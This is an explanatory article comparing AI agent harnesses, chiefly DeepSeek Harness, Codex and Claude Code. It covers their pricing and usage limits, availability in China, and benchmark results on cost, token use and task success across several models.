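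A subscription doesn't buy a fixed amount of work, because the companies limit use and change the limits often. In July, OpenAI reset everyone's limits as its agents passed successive million-user milestones, and it suspended the five-hour cap on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Anthropic responded within hours of the seven-million milestone by extending a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. For someone who always reached the weekly limit, the increase was equivalent to a price cut of a third.

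At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, $20 pays for nearly 900 of the fifty-step sessions described earlier, or about 87 sessions of 300 steps. Someone who tidies a few spreadsheets a month would spend less than a dollar with Harness, and a $20 subscription would be a waste unless they also wanted the chatbot.

Heavy users may pay more for Harness than for a basic subscription. The average Harness user's daily use costs an estimated 47 cents to $2.60 at list prices, or $14 to $78 over 30 days for someone who uses it that much every day. That person would also be using 60 million tokens a day, which a basic subscription might not allow.

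Business customers pay by usage on both sides. Franzen reports that usage-based sales brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) gives an average of under $75 a month for people who use Anthropic's enterprise plan for non-programming work. That is close to the top of the Harness range, but the two groups may do very different amounts of work and use different models.

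Long sessions are a problem for OpenAI's pricing too. 董 reports that in July OpenAI cut Codex's context limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems. Every step resends the history, so a session can become much more expensive under a higher limit. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens, and users of the official API pay for however much of that they fill.

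### Availability in China

Harness doesn't get around the restrictions that keep Codex and Claude Code out of mainland China. A Chinese company can select Claude on the Harness settings page, but it still needs an Anthropic account, which Anthropic won't knowingly sell it.

Some people in Chinese companies evidently use the American products anyway, since ByteDance has reportedly limited its staff's use of Claude and Codex.

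For most Chinese offices, then, the practical alternatives to Harness are domestic. One is WorkBuddy, from the internet company Tencent. 虎嗅's essay contrasts WorkBuddy's crowded interface, which shows users every function, with the very plain one Harness had in August. Tencent competes with DeepSeek here but is also one of its largest new investors, and DeepSeek lists WorkBuddy as an official partner. If a WorkBuddy user chooses a DeepSeek model through the official API, DeepSeek earns the same as it would from a Harness user, but that use doesn't add to Harness's 1.54 million daily users.

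### The same model in Codex and in Harness

Harness running V4.1 Flash and Codex running an OpenAI model differ in both harness and model. Researchers have to run the same model in both harnesses to find out what the harness contributes.

Jiang and colleagues did this in their October report, which tested a way of saving tokens. They first ran the unmodified versions of Codex and DeepSeek Harness on the same problems. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a collection of short Python exercises. Alibaba makes the Qwen model, and Xiaomi makes MiMo-v2.6-pro.

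| Test and model | Solved in Codex | Solved in Harness | Tokens per problem, Codex | Tokens per problem, Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen | 89 of 98 | 70 of 98 | 66,720 | 96,280 |
| MBPP, Qwen | 236 of 257 | 232 of 257 | 129,550 | 53,980 |
| HumanEval, MiMo | 92 of 98 | 95 of 98 | 62,600 | 11,620 |
| MBPP, MiMo | 248 of 257 | 251 of 257 | 47,560 | 6,200 |

Neither Harness nor Codex did better in every comparison. With the Qwen model, Codex solved 19 more HumanEval problems and used fewer tokens. On MBPP, the same model did about equally well in both, but Codex used 2.4 times as many tokens. With MiMo, Harness solved three more problems in each test, which could easily be luck, and used between an eighth and a fifth as many tokens. Jiang and colleagues accounted for MiMo's token use slightly differently in Codex, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but that difference alone is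 unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The number of requests helps explain the Qwen results. On HumanEval, the model made 9.7 requests per problem in Harness and 5.4 in Codex. On MBPP the numbers were close, at 6.4 and 6.9. Dividing tokens by requests gives about 8,500 to 9,900 tokens per request in Harness and 12,500 to 18,700 in Codex. Harness's requests were shorter in both tests, but it lost its advantage on HumanEval because the model needed so many more of them. Something about the combination of that model, harness and set of exercises made the agent repeat work without making progress. The researchers had also told every agent to save tokens, which most users never do, and which may affect one harness more than the other.

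The available results don't show that DeepSeek's models do best in DeepSeek's own harness. 虎嗅's essay gives a good reason to expect that they would, since DeepSeek can adjust how Harness handles tool calls, reasoning and caching before it releases a new model. Jiang and colleagues also ran one of DeepSeek's Flash models on GAIA2-mini, a small set of tasks in which an agent works with simulated everyday apps. It succeeded on roughly 9 to 10% of the tasks in Codex, using about 615,000 tokens per task, and on 8 to 9% in Harness, using about 748,000. With success rates this low, a one-point difference means almost nothing.

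Another test had the opposite result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, controlling simple web pages from screenshots, completed 98.33% of 480 tasks in Harness and 87.50% in OpenAI's own Codex. This doesn't support a general conclusion, because neither company designed its harness mainly for clicking on small web pages, and the researchers had to adapt both for the test.

### Sorting files with nine models and five harnesses

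A larger comparison suggests that the choice of harness usually matters little for accuracy. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 150 filing tasks, which are closer to office work than a Python exercise is. In each task, the agent has to sort between 36 and 60 loose records into folders and subfolders. The records are sentences from meeting summaries in a third of the tasks, comments from software issue trackers in another third, and excerpts from design proposals in the rest.

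The researchers took the records from sources that already had a structure, so they could compare the agent's folders with the original structure. To score the result, they take records three at a time and check whether the agent has put the same two closest together as the source does. They give equal weight to the upper and lower folder levels, ignore folder names, and deduct a little for needless folders. An agent that loses or changes a record gets zero for the task, and a perfect match gets 100.

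Ou and colleagues ran nine models in Codex, DeepSeek Harness, Pi, DeepAgents and a simple harness of their own with only five tools. The best result, 83.2, came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in DeepSeek Harness. That makes a good headline for DeepSeek, but the same model scored at least 80.9 in every harness and beat all the other models in each of them. Here is how five others did:

| Model | Score in Harness | Score in Codex | Range across all five harnesses |
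|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 70.5–72.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 68.6–70.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.0–66.5 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 56.7 | 53.8 | 53.8–57.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 52.5–57.9 |

The models' average scores span about 27 points, while the average effect of each harness is less than one point. Harness scored higher than Codex with four of these five models, but the difference was larger than a point only with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model. Each agent tried each task once, and many tasks reuse the same source documents, so half-point differences are weak evidence.

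The two weakest models in the table varied most between harnesses. This fits Dai's observation that better models need less guidance from the software around them. A harness could therefore matter more to people who run small, cheap models than to those who pay for the best.

These tasks, such as sorting sixty short files, rarely require an agent to recover from a crash, shorten a long history or coordinate helpers. A harness with five tools kept up with the large ones here, but the differences could be much greater on a job that lasts all night. Ou and colleagues also didn't include a DeepSeek model, so their results don't cover the combination that most Harness users have.

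### What the model contributes

The reverse experiment keeps the harness the same and changes the model. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 tasks in Unity, a program for making video games, and checks the results with 1,178 tests that the agents couldn't see. One task is to build a firework explosion. The study covers 21 models and nine harnesses, with one attempt per task and a one-hour limit. On average, agents passed 80.9% of the tests on easy tasks and 35.2% on hard ones.

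Zhou and colleagues ran models in their makers' own harnesses where these existed, which is how most people use them but mixes the two effects. They therefore also ran some of the models in TJ Codely, a harness built for Unity. Four of those results show how DeepSeek's models compare with American ones when the harness is the same:

| Model in TJ Codely | All tasks | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Cost per task |
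|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.8% | 94.5% | 46.5% | $49.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.1% | 90.5% | 31.7% | $8.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.3% | 84.6% | 42.1% | $19.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7% | 89.2% | 34.2% | $4.03 |

Overall, V4 Flash came within about seven points of Claude Opus 5 at a twelfth of the cost. On easy tasks, both DeepSeek models beat GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard tasks, they trailed both American models by 8 to 15 points. All four models have newer versions now, so the gaps may have changed.

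Switching harnesses would probably not close such a gap. A person with routine work can use DeepSeek's cheap models and lose little. For harder work, a stronger model is likely to help more than a different harness. Harness users can connect an Anthropic or OpenAI model without leaving the program, provided the company sells its models where they live.

Most of this evidence doesn't cover Claude Code. In Composio's August test, run before Harness was public, Claude Code matched Codex but cost more per success. There is no known test of Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness running the same model, so nobody can yet say which makes better use of a given model.
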